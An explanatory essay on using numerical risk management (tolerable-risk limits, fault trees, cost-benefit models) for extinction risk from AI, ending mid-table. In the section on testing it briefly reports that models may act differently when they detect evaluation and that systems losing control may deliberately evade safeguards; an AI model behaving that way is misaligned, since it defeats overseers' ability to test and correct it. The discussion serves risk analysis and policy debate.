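# Risk management by numbers and catastrophic AI risk that cannot be measured

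## What risk management by numbers needs, and why extinction is a hard case

Risk management by numbers means estimating how often something will go wrong and how much damage it will do, then using both estimates to decide whether an activity may go ahead and on what conditions. Insurers, nuclear regulators and aircraft engineers work this way. Governments have begun to ask the same of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model the large-scale risks of their products. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for state-of-the-art methods without defining them.

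The most serious of these risks is human extinction. Some researchers fear that people could use advanced AI to make weapons capable of killing everyone, or that humans could lose control of AI systems with the same result. No such catastrophe has happened, it could happen only once, and experts disagree about its probability. Whether the usual risk management methods can handle it depends on what those methods need to work.

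### Frequency data and the price of car insurance

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many international safety standards. It also gives an older formula by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who described a risk by what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected loss. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 dollars and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million dollars both have an expected loss of 10 dollars.

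Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers in one city. Its records show that 5,000 of them make a claim in a normal year, for 4,000 dollars on average. The probability of a claim is then 5 per cent and the expected loss is 200 dollars per driver, so the insurer charges 200 dollars plus an amount for running costs and profit. It cannot predict which drivers will crash, but it does not need to, because if their accidents are independent, the number of claims in most years will be within about 140 of 5,000, a difference of less than 3 per cent.

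The records are frequency data, which count how often an event has happened in many comparable cases. Statisticians call these cases a reference class. The insurer can narrow the class by age or type of car, and the price will change. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, suggests that estimates for car accidents might vary by about 20 per cent depending on which past data are used, which is good enough for an insurance company.

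### Fault trees and event trees

Some accidents are too rare for such records, so engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They break a possible accident into steps, give each step a probability, and combine the probabilities. American nuclear regulators first did this on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. PRA relies on diagrams called fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes, and event trees, which trace a mishap forward to its possible outcomes.

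An imaginary plant has a cooling system that must start if a pipe breaks. The system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both run off one emergency power supply. In tests, each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts and the power supply fails once in 1,000. The fault tree for "no cooling" has two branches. Both pumps can fail, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or the power supply can fail, with a probability of 0.001. Either would leave the plant without cooling, so the engineer adds the two probabilities and gets 0.0011, or about one failure in 900 attempts. The power supply accounts for ten-elevenths of that figure, so it is the part to improve.

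The event tree starts from the broken pipe. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years, and the building around the plant fails to contain a leak one time in ten.

| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling starts | 0.01 × 0.9989 | about once in 100 years |
| Cooling fails, building holds | 0.01 × 0.0011 × 0.9 | about once in 100,000 years |
| Cooling fails, building leaks | 0.01 × 0.0011 × 0.1 | about once in 900,000 years |

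Engineers calculate the last figure from repeated tests of individual parts and a diagram of how the parts depend on one another, since nobody has watched this plant for 900,000 years. The figure is only as good as the diagram. If a manufacturing flaw makes the second pump fail in one of every ten cases where the first one does, both fail once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 10,000, and leaks become almost twice as frequent. Such dependence is hard to track in a large model. Jackson and colleagues count ten pairs of possibly related quantities in a model with five parameters and forty-five in a model with ten, and they report that most current models of AI risk assume independence.

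### What a record without failures can prove

When a plant has run for years without an accident, statisticians can use that record to estimate an upper bound on its accident rate. If a trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Any higher failure rate would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

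*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example. An old contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, which is twelve times the known rate for the old agent. The clean record therefore does not show that the new agent is even as safe as the old one.

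The same method shows how much evidence a very strong safety claim would need. Suppose a designer says the probability that a reactor will have a certain accident is no more than one in ten million per year. Setting 3/*n* equal to 0.0000001 gives *n* = 30 million reactor-years without the accident, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The world has accumulated a little over 20,000, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. The 415 reactors that the German reactor-safety organisation GRS lists as operating would take about 72,000 years to accumulate the rest. Even 20,000 reactor-years without the accident would support a claim of only about one in 6,700 per year, and the real record includes Chernobyl and Fukushima.

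Claims of a one in ten million probability therefore rest on fault trees and event trees. These calculations may be wrong or incomplete, which is called model error.

### Three rules for using an estimate

Regulators and companies need a rule before an estimate can settle anything, and they commonly use one of three, or a mixture.

A tolerable-risk limit is the highest probability of a given harm at which an activity may go ahead. If the limit for a leak at the imaginary plant is one in a million per year, the plant's risk of 1.1 in a million is too high. The plant must reduce that risk or close, whatever the reduction costs.

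"As low as reasonably practicable", a standard from British safety law, requires a plant's operator to keep reducing risk even after meeting the limit, until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly out of proportion to the safety gained.

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a safety measure with the value, in money, of the harm it prevents. Suppose a leak would do 10 billion dollars of damage. The expected loss is then 11,000 dollars a year, and a second, independent power supply would cut it to about 1,000. The second supply is worth buying if it costs less than 10,000 dollars a year. If it cost 15,000, a cost-benefit analyst would reject it, but an inspector applying the British standard might still require it, because 15,000 is not grossly out of proportion to 10,000.

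All three rules take the probability as given.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), asked what happens when probabilities are not given. He wanted to explain why businesses make profits at all. If firms knew the probability of every possible outcome, he argued, they could spread their losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost, as a car insurer does. Competition would then push prices down to cost, and nobody would earn a profit. Profit must therefore come from situations in which nobody knows the probabilities. Knight used "risk" for the measurable kind of ignorance, the only kind firms can insure against. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* quotes his view that this kind "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". He used "uncertainty" for the kind that nobody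 can measure.

Many statisticians reject such a sharp line. Anyone can state a subjective probability, which expresses a degree of belief and does not require frequency data, and can revise it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. For AI, Touzet and colleagues recommend asking experts for probabilities under a formal procedure designed to limit bias, then updating the answers with test results. They also warn against giving a number extra weight just because it looks precise.

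When the evidence contains no failures, the result depends mostly on the analyst's starting belief. Winkler and colleagues show this with their 167 patients. If the analyst assumes that the new agent is probably about as dangerous as the old one, the upper bound falls from 1.8 per cent to 0.11 per cent. Statisticians also have several standard starting points that supposedly express no opinion, and these give upper bounds anywhere from nearly zero to 1.8 per cent on the same data. This is tolerable for a contrast agent, because the old agent is a sensible guide and data from more patients will soon resolve the disagreement. Where there is neither a sensible guide nor more data to come, two careful people can start with very different beliefs and continue to disagree.

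Deep uncertainty is a state in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. It involves more than a missing number. Engineers at the imaginary plant might argue over whether a pump fails once in 100 attempts or once in 50, but they would draw the same tree. Jackson and colleagues find that in catastrophic AI risk, experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the values to put into them.

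### What breaks when the harm is extinction by AI

The lack of past cases is the obvious difficulty, but it would not by itself prevent an estimate. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike big enough to wipe out humanity, yet astronomers can estimate how often one should occur. AI as Normal Technology explains that they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between an asteroid's size and its frequency. No comparable law covers the path from today's AI to extinction, which runs through future inventions and the decisions of governments. The 3/*n* rule does not help either. If each year of advanced AI counts as one trial, ten years without an extinction would only support an upper bound of about 26 per cent a year, and it is far from clear that a year is the right unit. Living people can also only ever find zero extinctions in their own record, however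 high the risk has been, which arguably makes that record weaker evidence of safety than a pump's would be.

Extinction also leaves no chance to try again. An insurer can cover the cost of a bad crash because thousands of other drivers paid premiums and did not crash, and aircraft designers can learn from a mistake because investigators recover the wreckage and the next model is better. Touzet and colleagues want AI risk models to be revised in the same way after every incident and every test. That can work for near misses and smaller disasters but not for extinction, so any estimate of extinction risk has to be good enough beforehand.

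The AI being assessed keeps changing. The 3/*n* rule assumes that every trial has the same odds, which is roughly true of a pump of a given design. AI developers replace their models with more capable ones, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such improvements can suddenly shift the probabilities. Developers also have no blueprint they could use to draw a fault tree. They make an AI model by fitting billions or trillions of adjustable values to data, and they cannot say what most of those values do. Companies instead measure a model's abilities and treat certain levels of ability as triggers for safeguards. Touzet and colleagues object that an ability is a source of risk and belongs among the inputs to a risk calculation.

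Testing a pump gives a sample of how it behaves, but testing an AI system might not, because attackers and the system itself may adapt. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a system that detects phishing, the fraudulent messages criminals use to steal passwords. If it stops 100 attempts in a row, the 3/*n* rule suggests that at most 3 per cent will get through. But the attackers learn from each failure, so the next attempt is not a fresh draw from the same pool, and the rule understates the danger. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently for that reason, a problem called "evaluation awareness" that experts raised at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues. In some scenarios where humans lose control, the system deliberately evades its safeguards.

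Extinction would also kill everyone whom risk management is meant to serve. Insurance and the law of damages both assume a survivor who receives money. Cost-benefit analysis assumes that someone can say what the loss is worth, but people disagree about whether the loss from extinction includes only the people alive now or also the generations who would have followed.

Other harms from AI do not share all these features. To estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues describe starting with historical data on attacks, then asking experts how much AI raises each step's chance of success. Estimates like these can be checked against future crimes. There are no past human extinctions to start from and there will be no later ones to check against, which is why people who agree about the risk of phishing can disagree completely about the risk of extinction.

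### Five positions

Some want regulators to set a tolerable-risk limit for AI, as other dangerous industries have, and to make developers show that they are below it. Others would weigh costs against benefits using rough subjective probabilities, arguing that every decision about AI assumes some probability and it is better to state it. Supporters of a precautionary approach hold that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. They would act without waiting for a probability, if necessary by drawing red lines that rule out certain systems whatever their benefits. AI as Normal Technology argues that estimates of extinction risk are guesses and that governments should not restrict anyone's freedom based on them. Still others worry about how numbers affect an audience. They fear that "riskification", the presentation of a threat as one more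 risk to manage over the long term, reduces the urgency that a threat of extinction ought to produce.

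## The case for a tolerable-risk limit on AI

Supporters of a tolerable-risk limit want governments to hold AI developers to a stated level of risk, as they already do with companies that build aircraft or nuclear reactors. One of the best-known is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook.

### The burden of proof

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down. Russell replied that slowing down alone was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he wanted "a barrier across the track", which a developer could cross only by demonstrating that its system had the necessary safety properties. He thought Amodei's essay asked for this too.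 He pointed out that a new aeroplane must meet safety requirements before it carries passengers, and that the same goes for medicines.

When a catastrophic risk cannot be measured, whether an AI system goes ahead can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose careful estimates of a system's chance of causing a catastrophe range from one in a million to one in ten. If a regulator must prove danger before it can intervene, the system goes ahead, because nobody can prove the higher figure. Requiring the developer to prove safety would instead hold the system back until someone could rule that figure out.

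Supporters add that developers already accept some level of risk, whether or not they state it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a company that, by releasing a model, accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that somebody will obtain a biological weapon. They call a tolerable-risk limit a "risk threshold" and see an advantage in setting it early. A company that has finished a model has strong incentives to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder.

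### Limits for aircraft and reactors

In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues take this figure from a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration circular. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 333 years to fly a billion hours.

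Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses two levels of risk, which appear in its consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. For workers, the upper level is 1 in 1,000 per year. Koessler and colleagues give the public's figures "per plant-year", but ONR's figures are for one person's risk per year. A limit per plant would let someone who lived near two plants face twice the risk.

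ONR's risk framework has no legal status, and an installation above its upper level may keep operating if its operator can show that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. Inspectors then ask the operator for a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as it reasonably can, and may consider a shutdown if there is no plan.

Many other fields have numerical limits on risk. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects them, includes a European standard under which a concert hall or grandstand should have no more than about a 1 in 10 million chance of structural failure in a year. An American rule allows a rocket launch to expose any one member of the public to a risk of 1 in a million. The post argues that many people accept probabilities of human extinction far above the limits that protect a single life, and that extinction should have a much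 stricter limit than the collapse of a skyscraper because humanity could not recover from it.

### Frequency-severity curves

A limit on one person's risk does not distinguish an accident that kills one person from an accident that kills a thousand. To account for this, engineers draw a frequency-severity curve, or F/N curve, with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people on the vertical axis. Both scales go up in multiples of ten. F. R. Farmer, a British reactor-safety specialist, proposed a limit curve of this kind in 1967, using the amount of radioactive iodine released instead of deaths. Accidents above his curve were too frequent for their size.

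A regulator can draw a limit as a downward-sloping line, and an operator then has to show that its own curve lies below it. The slope reflects the regulator's attitude to large accidents. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, so the expected number of deaths per year stays the same. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times as rare. The Dutch nuclear regulator uses a slope of −2, with limits of 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 people and 1 in a billion for 1,000.

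Regulators in different countries disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the British limit for transporting dangerous substances makes an accident with 1,000 deaths unacceptable if its probability is above 1 in 10,000 per year. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Koessler and colleagues suspect that most regulators copied their limits from other industries or countries. Few seem to have worked out what society would gain or lose at different levels.

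### Extending a curve to eight billion deaths

ONR's upper level for the risk of accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 per year, counting all accidents at a site. Human extinction would kill 80 million times as many people as an accident with 100 deaths. The table extends ONR's level from 100 deaths to the world's whole population.

| Deaths | Highest yearly frequency, slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope −2 |
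|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 640 quintillion |

Suppose AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction over the next century, or about 1 in 10,000 per year. That is 800 million times the limit with a slope of −1 and 64 quadrillion times the limit with a slope of −2. If the chance were 1 per cent in a single year, both multiples would be a hundred times larger.

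Anyone who accepts the gentler line can conclude that the risk is too high without an accurate estimate, because the risk would still be 800 times the limit if the 1 per cent figure were a million times too large. But the 1 per cent was only an assumption, and the calculation is no evidence for it. Nor does the calculation show that society would choose a limit of 1 in 8 trillion. ONR meant its figure for radiation accidents at one site, and the table extrapolates it across almost eight powers of ten. Regulators' limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, so regulators could hardly be expected to agree on a limit for eight billion deaths.

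ONR's limit for individuals can be applied to extinction without being extended. Extinction would kill everybody, so each person's yearly risk of dying from it equals its yearly probability. A 1 per cent chance over a century puts everyone at about 1 in 10,000 per year, the level that ONR calls unacceptable for a member of the public. A 10 per cent chance over 20 years would be about 50 times that level. People who believe the second estimate can therefore reject the extended curve and still find the risk intolerable by ordinary British standards. For people who believe the first, the answer depends on whether eight billion deaths at once are worse than the individual risks alone would suggest.

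### Proposed limits for extinction

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell starts from an acceptable chance of 1 in 10 million per year for a nuclear meltdown. Extinction would be much worse, so he puts its acceptable chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

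The article also gives company leaders' estimates of the probability that AI will cause catastrophic harm to humanity. Amodei said 25 per cent, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai 10 per cent and Elon Musk 20 per cent. If these were yearly risks of extinction, AI would exceed Russell's limit by a factor of at least 10 million. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Russell said the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", after he mentioned engineers at AI companies who put the risk at 60 or 70 per cent.

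Russell's limit is yearly, however, and the leaders did not say that their estimates were for a single year. A 10 per cent chance spread over 50 years is about 0.2 per cent per year, which is 200,000 to 2 million times his limit and close to his first answer. People still make estimates in this range. CBS News published *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) in September.

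Russell's starting point of 1 in 10 million is stricter than most nuclear practice. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists official targets for damage to a reactor's core (roughly, a meltdown) that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year. Only the French and Russian targets for a large release of radioactive material, a rarer and worse event, are set at 1 in 10 million. If Russell had started from 1 in 100,000 and tightened it by the same factors, his limit would have been between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million.

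Russell allows little for extinction being worse than a meltdown, which is very generous to developers. A 1 in 100 million yearly risk of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 lives per year. ONR's level for accidents that kill 100 people is an expected loss of one life per thousand years. Russell judges it reasonable to make the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than for meltdown, but offers no calculation. This hardly affects his conclusion, because a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent is far above any of these limits.

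He does not expect developers to decide the figures. In an earlier interview with NDTV, he asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

### Using a limit to set capability thresholds

A tolerable-risk limit requires that the probability of harm greater than some severity S not exceed a set probability p. Koessler and colleagues give the example that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They limit the increase because cybercrime existed before AI, and they use percentage points because a relative increase can mislead. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If the danger is an AI system escaping human control, there is no earlier level of risk to subtract, so the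 limit applies to the whole risk.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger safeguards or a halt, and use tolerable-risk limits to help decide where those thresholds belong. They do not recommend that a company simply compare a risk estimate with the limit and decide, because tests of a model's abilities are much less uncertain than estimates of its risk. Risk is hard to estimate because there are no past cases to draw on and little insight into how AI systems work. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

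Suppose a regulator forbids any model that would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000. Analysts estimate that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a one in a million chance of success. They also judge that a model able to solve laboratory problems for such a group would double its chance. The model would then raise the yearly chance of an attack by 20 in a million, twice the limit, so the ability to solve those problems becomes the capability threshold. If a safeguard stopped three-quarters of the extra successes, the rise would fall to 5 in a million, and a company that used the safeguard could release the model.

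The number of groups and their chances are as hard to estimate as any other figures. If there were 100 groups instead of 20, even the protected model would be over the limit. But the company has to state its assumptions before it tests a particular model, and outsiders can dispute those assumptions. The method also makes thresholds for different dangers comparable. Without a common limit, a company might tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing.

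American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way, to judge whether plants need new safety requirements. For AI, Koessler and colleagues want even the capability thresholds to depend partly on factors such as expert judgement and the model's benefits. They would also give the limit a small direct role. Exceeding it might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. If risk estimates become more reliable, the limit could have a larger role.

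### What experts think about thresholds

Experts seem to favour this cautious use. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Ratings ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and most statements drew between 110 and 160 answers.

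| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a limit | 1.44 |
| There should be a limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating the risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Tolerable-risk limits should inform decisions to release a system | 1.22 |
| Exceeding a limit should lead to a strict decision rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
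| Only governments should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Only AI companies should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts supported a limit but doubted that anybody could measure whether a system was below it, which probably explains their neutrality about a strict rule. They were lukewarm about basing the limit on expert opinion, limits in other industries or cost-benefit analysis, which all scored about 0.6. The statement that limits from other industries may not suit AI scored 0.82, which counts against Russell's argument from nuclear power.

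Respondents from private companies were neutral about deriving capability thresholds from tolerable-risk limits (−0.08), while other respondents leaned in favour (0.70). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea and that their questions may have implied it, so the ratings are better evidence of how experts would design a limit than of how much they want one.

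The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took public comments on its website, but only 45 people responded. They were volunteers with an interest in the subject, not a representative sample of the population, so a regulator cannot learn from their answers how safe people in general want AI to be. One of them objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

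### Who consents on behalf of everyone

People who live near a nuclear plant usually get electricity from it, and they can vote for a government that would close it. An extinction risk from AI falls on everyone, including people who will never use the product and people in countries with no say over the company that makes it. Market Realist's *Top researcher warns Big Tech’s AI race is like playing ‘Russian roulette’* (2026) quotes Russell as calling it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with every human life.

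A limit set by one government would only partly answer the complaint. If the United States decided that a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million was tolerable, it would also be deciding for people in India and Nigeria. Koessler and colleagues note that AI companies sell their services everywhere, so a limit may have to cover harm anywhere. They also say regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the level. The experts in the survey preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and the people affected, with an average of 1.08. No existing panel represents the world's eight billion people, and none could include future generations.

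The best argument for a tolerable-risk limit is that companies already choose a level of risk for everyone, in private, each time they release a model without stating a limit. An elected government that chose openly would have a better claim to make that decision, and a treaty among many governments would have a better claim still. This is reason enough to prefer a public limit to a private one, but not evidence that people have agreed to any particular number.

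### Why any risk of extinction should be tolerable

Nobody could ever prove that the probability of an activity killing everyone was exactly zero. A limit of zero, which some critics consider the only acceptable one, would therefore prohibit any activity for which somebody could imagine a path to extinction. Stopping AI might also carry risks if advanced systems would have helped to prevent a pandemic or some other disaster.

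The main disagreement is whether those benefits justify a limit above zero. Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher limit for an activity with greater benefits, and they treat the trade-off as a question for society. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that humanity faces no looming threat to its survival that only superintelligent AI could remove, and so has no reason to gamble. Someone who expected AI to cure most diseases within a decade might accept more risk, but the people who would bear that risk might not share the expectation.

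The nuclear regulator ONR expects operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" accidents that could lead to a large or early release of radioactive material. They can do this by showing that the accident is physically impossible, or by including safety measures that make it extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". Besides calculating a frequency, the operator must make an argument from the plant's design, with several independent barriers. A similar rule for AI would require developers to explain why a catastrophe could not happen, as well as how rarely they expect one. Few could do so for systems whose inner workings they do not understand.

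### Whether a developer could show compliance

EDF Energy's documents for the UK EPR, a reactor design for British plants, are an example of compliance. They add up the risk that different types of radioactive release pose to a person outside the site and compare the total with the regulator's numerical targets. The calculation draws on a detailed design and a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and AI developers have no equivalent of these. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose systems and that the field still lacks a stable scientific consensus.

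A clean safety record could not show that a developer meets such a limit. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need 300 million years without an extinction to support Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million per year. Supporting the ONR level extended with a slope of −1 would take 24 trillion years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. Only an argument about how the system works could support such a claim, and that argument is subject to model error. Suppose a developer calculates a tiny risk, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the true risk is 1 per cent per year. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, a thousand times Russell's looser limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to be sure enough of its argument to put the chance of such an error below 1 in a million.

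A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures and that companies use outside assessors. They also suggest having different assessors work on different steps of a possible attack, so that nobody can adjust the final result. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* favours very low risk but still opposes regulators asking for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

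Russell would presumably reply that a developer who cannot show compliance should not go ahead, just as an aircraft maker would not. This position is consistent, but it makes the choice of number almost irrelevant for now. Limits of one in a million and one in a billion would both exclude any system whose risk nobody can bound, because the developer bears the burden of proof. The number would start to matter only when developers had arguments good enough to meet the first limit but not the second.

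Koessler and colleagues avoid that result by letting the limit inform decisions without determining them, but a company could then exceed the limit, report the fact and carry on. Where a hazard is great or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, ONR's inspectors may concentrate on the hazard itself. An inspector who did the same with AI would ask what a system could do if every estimate about it were wrong, and what would stop it.

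## The case for weighing costs and benefits with rough probabilities

Economists who favour cost-benefit analysis argue that any government policy on AI implies a view of the risk. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe acts as if the catastrophe were very unlikely or money could not prevent it, while one that bans advanced AI acts as if the danger outweighed all the benefits AI might bring. These economists prefer to write down a subjective probability, try higher and lower ones, and look for decisions that make sense across the range. If a measure is worth its cost at 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent, it is worth taking even if nobody knows which figure is right.

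### The value of a statistical life

Economists use the value of a statistical life to compare a risk of death with money. They often infer it from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. If workers want an extra 1,000 dollars a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, then 10,000 of them together accept 10 million dollars for one expected death. American agencies use a value of about 10 million dollars when they write safety rules. The figure applies to small changes in risk, not to what a person would accept for certain death.

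In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this value to extinction. He calculates that at 10 million dollars a life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person. American GDP is about 85,000 dollars a head, so the payment exceeds a year's income. But it protects all the remaining years of a person's life, perhaps forty or more, and people could spread it out. Over 20 years it comes to 5,000 dollars a year, or about 6 per cent of income.

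Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3 per cent. Americans cut back their activity so much that the economy lost nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP. He argues that people recently gave up a lot to avoid a smaller risk than many experts see in AI, though he does not claim that they gave up the right amount.

A 1 per cent risk is a hundred times larger than the risk in the job example. Because people cannot spend more than they have, simple multiplication may overstate what they would pay to avoid it. Jones built a model to account for this.

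### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which humanity either dies out or survives. They should keep moving money into safety until another dollar spent there would do no more good than it would in consumption. With no spending on safety, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent. Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

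A 40-year-old will have about 30 years left after the ten years, which Jones values at roughly 120 times a year's consumption. Removing a 0.5 per cent risk of losing those years is therefore worth 60 per cent of a year's consumption. A rough formula that allows for the limited effectiveness of the spending puts optimal spending at 40 per cent of GDP every year. The full model gives 15.8 per cent, because each further cut in consumption hurts more when people have already given up a lot. Spending 15.8 per cent would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

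| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Jones's starting values | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth 5 million dollars | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

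A government does not know which run resembles the real world, so it has to choose one level of spending for all of them. The first dollar spent on safety is worth about three dollars at the starting values and about the same on average across the runs, because larger returns in some runs make up for poor ones in others. Some spending is therefore worthwhile even though the best amount is zero in a third of the runs. This is the strongest form of the economists' argument, and it does not require knowing the probability.

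The same reasoning can be used to work out what level of risk would justify a policy. If Jones's other assumptions are right, spending nothing makes sense only when the risk is below about 0.3 per cent. An official who opposes all spending can be asked to defend an estimate that low, or to explain why the money would not reduce the risk.

But the ranges are Jones's own choices, and the effectiveness of spending may be even harder to estimate than the risk. Nobody has spent anything close to a year's GDP on AI safety. If a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk, the first dollar would return about 60 cents and the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

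### Accepting a risk of extinction for the sake of growth

The spending model assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), examines whether they should. In its simplest version, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1 per cent chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain from AI, so people should go on using it. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, the loss would be 12 per cent and they should never start. Even at 1 per cent they should eventually stop, because as they grow richer they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. In the model, they should stop when a year of life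 is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. On that assumption, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and carry a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk.

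Under the steeper assumption, rich and poor people should also make different choices. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American would value a year of life at only 2.5 times a year's consumption. For that person, a 2 per cent yearly risk would be as bad as losing 5 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. That person should accept the gamble and the average American should refuse it, so a single world policy would have to override one of them.

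In a second version, people face the whole risk at the moment they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which adopting AI is still worthwhile in Jones's calculation.

| What each doubling of consumption adds | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite at once | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
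|---|---|---|---|
| About the same each time | 35% | 93% | 57% |
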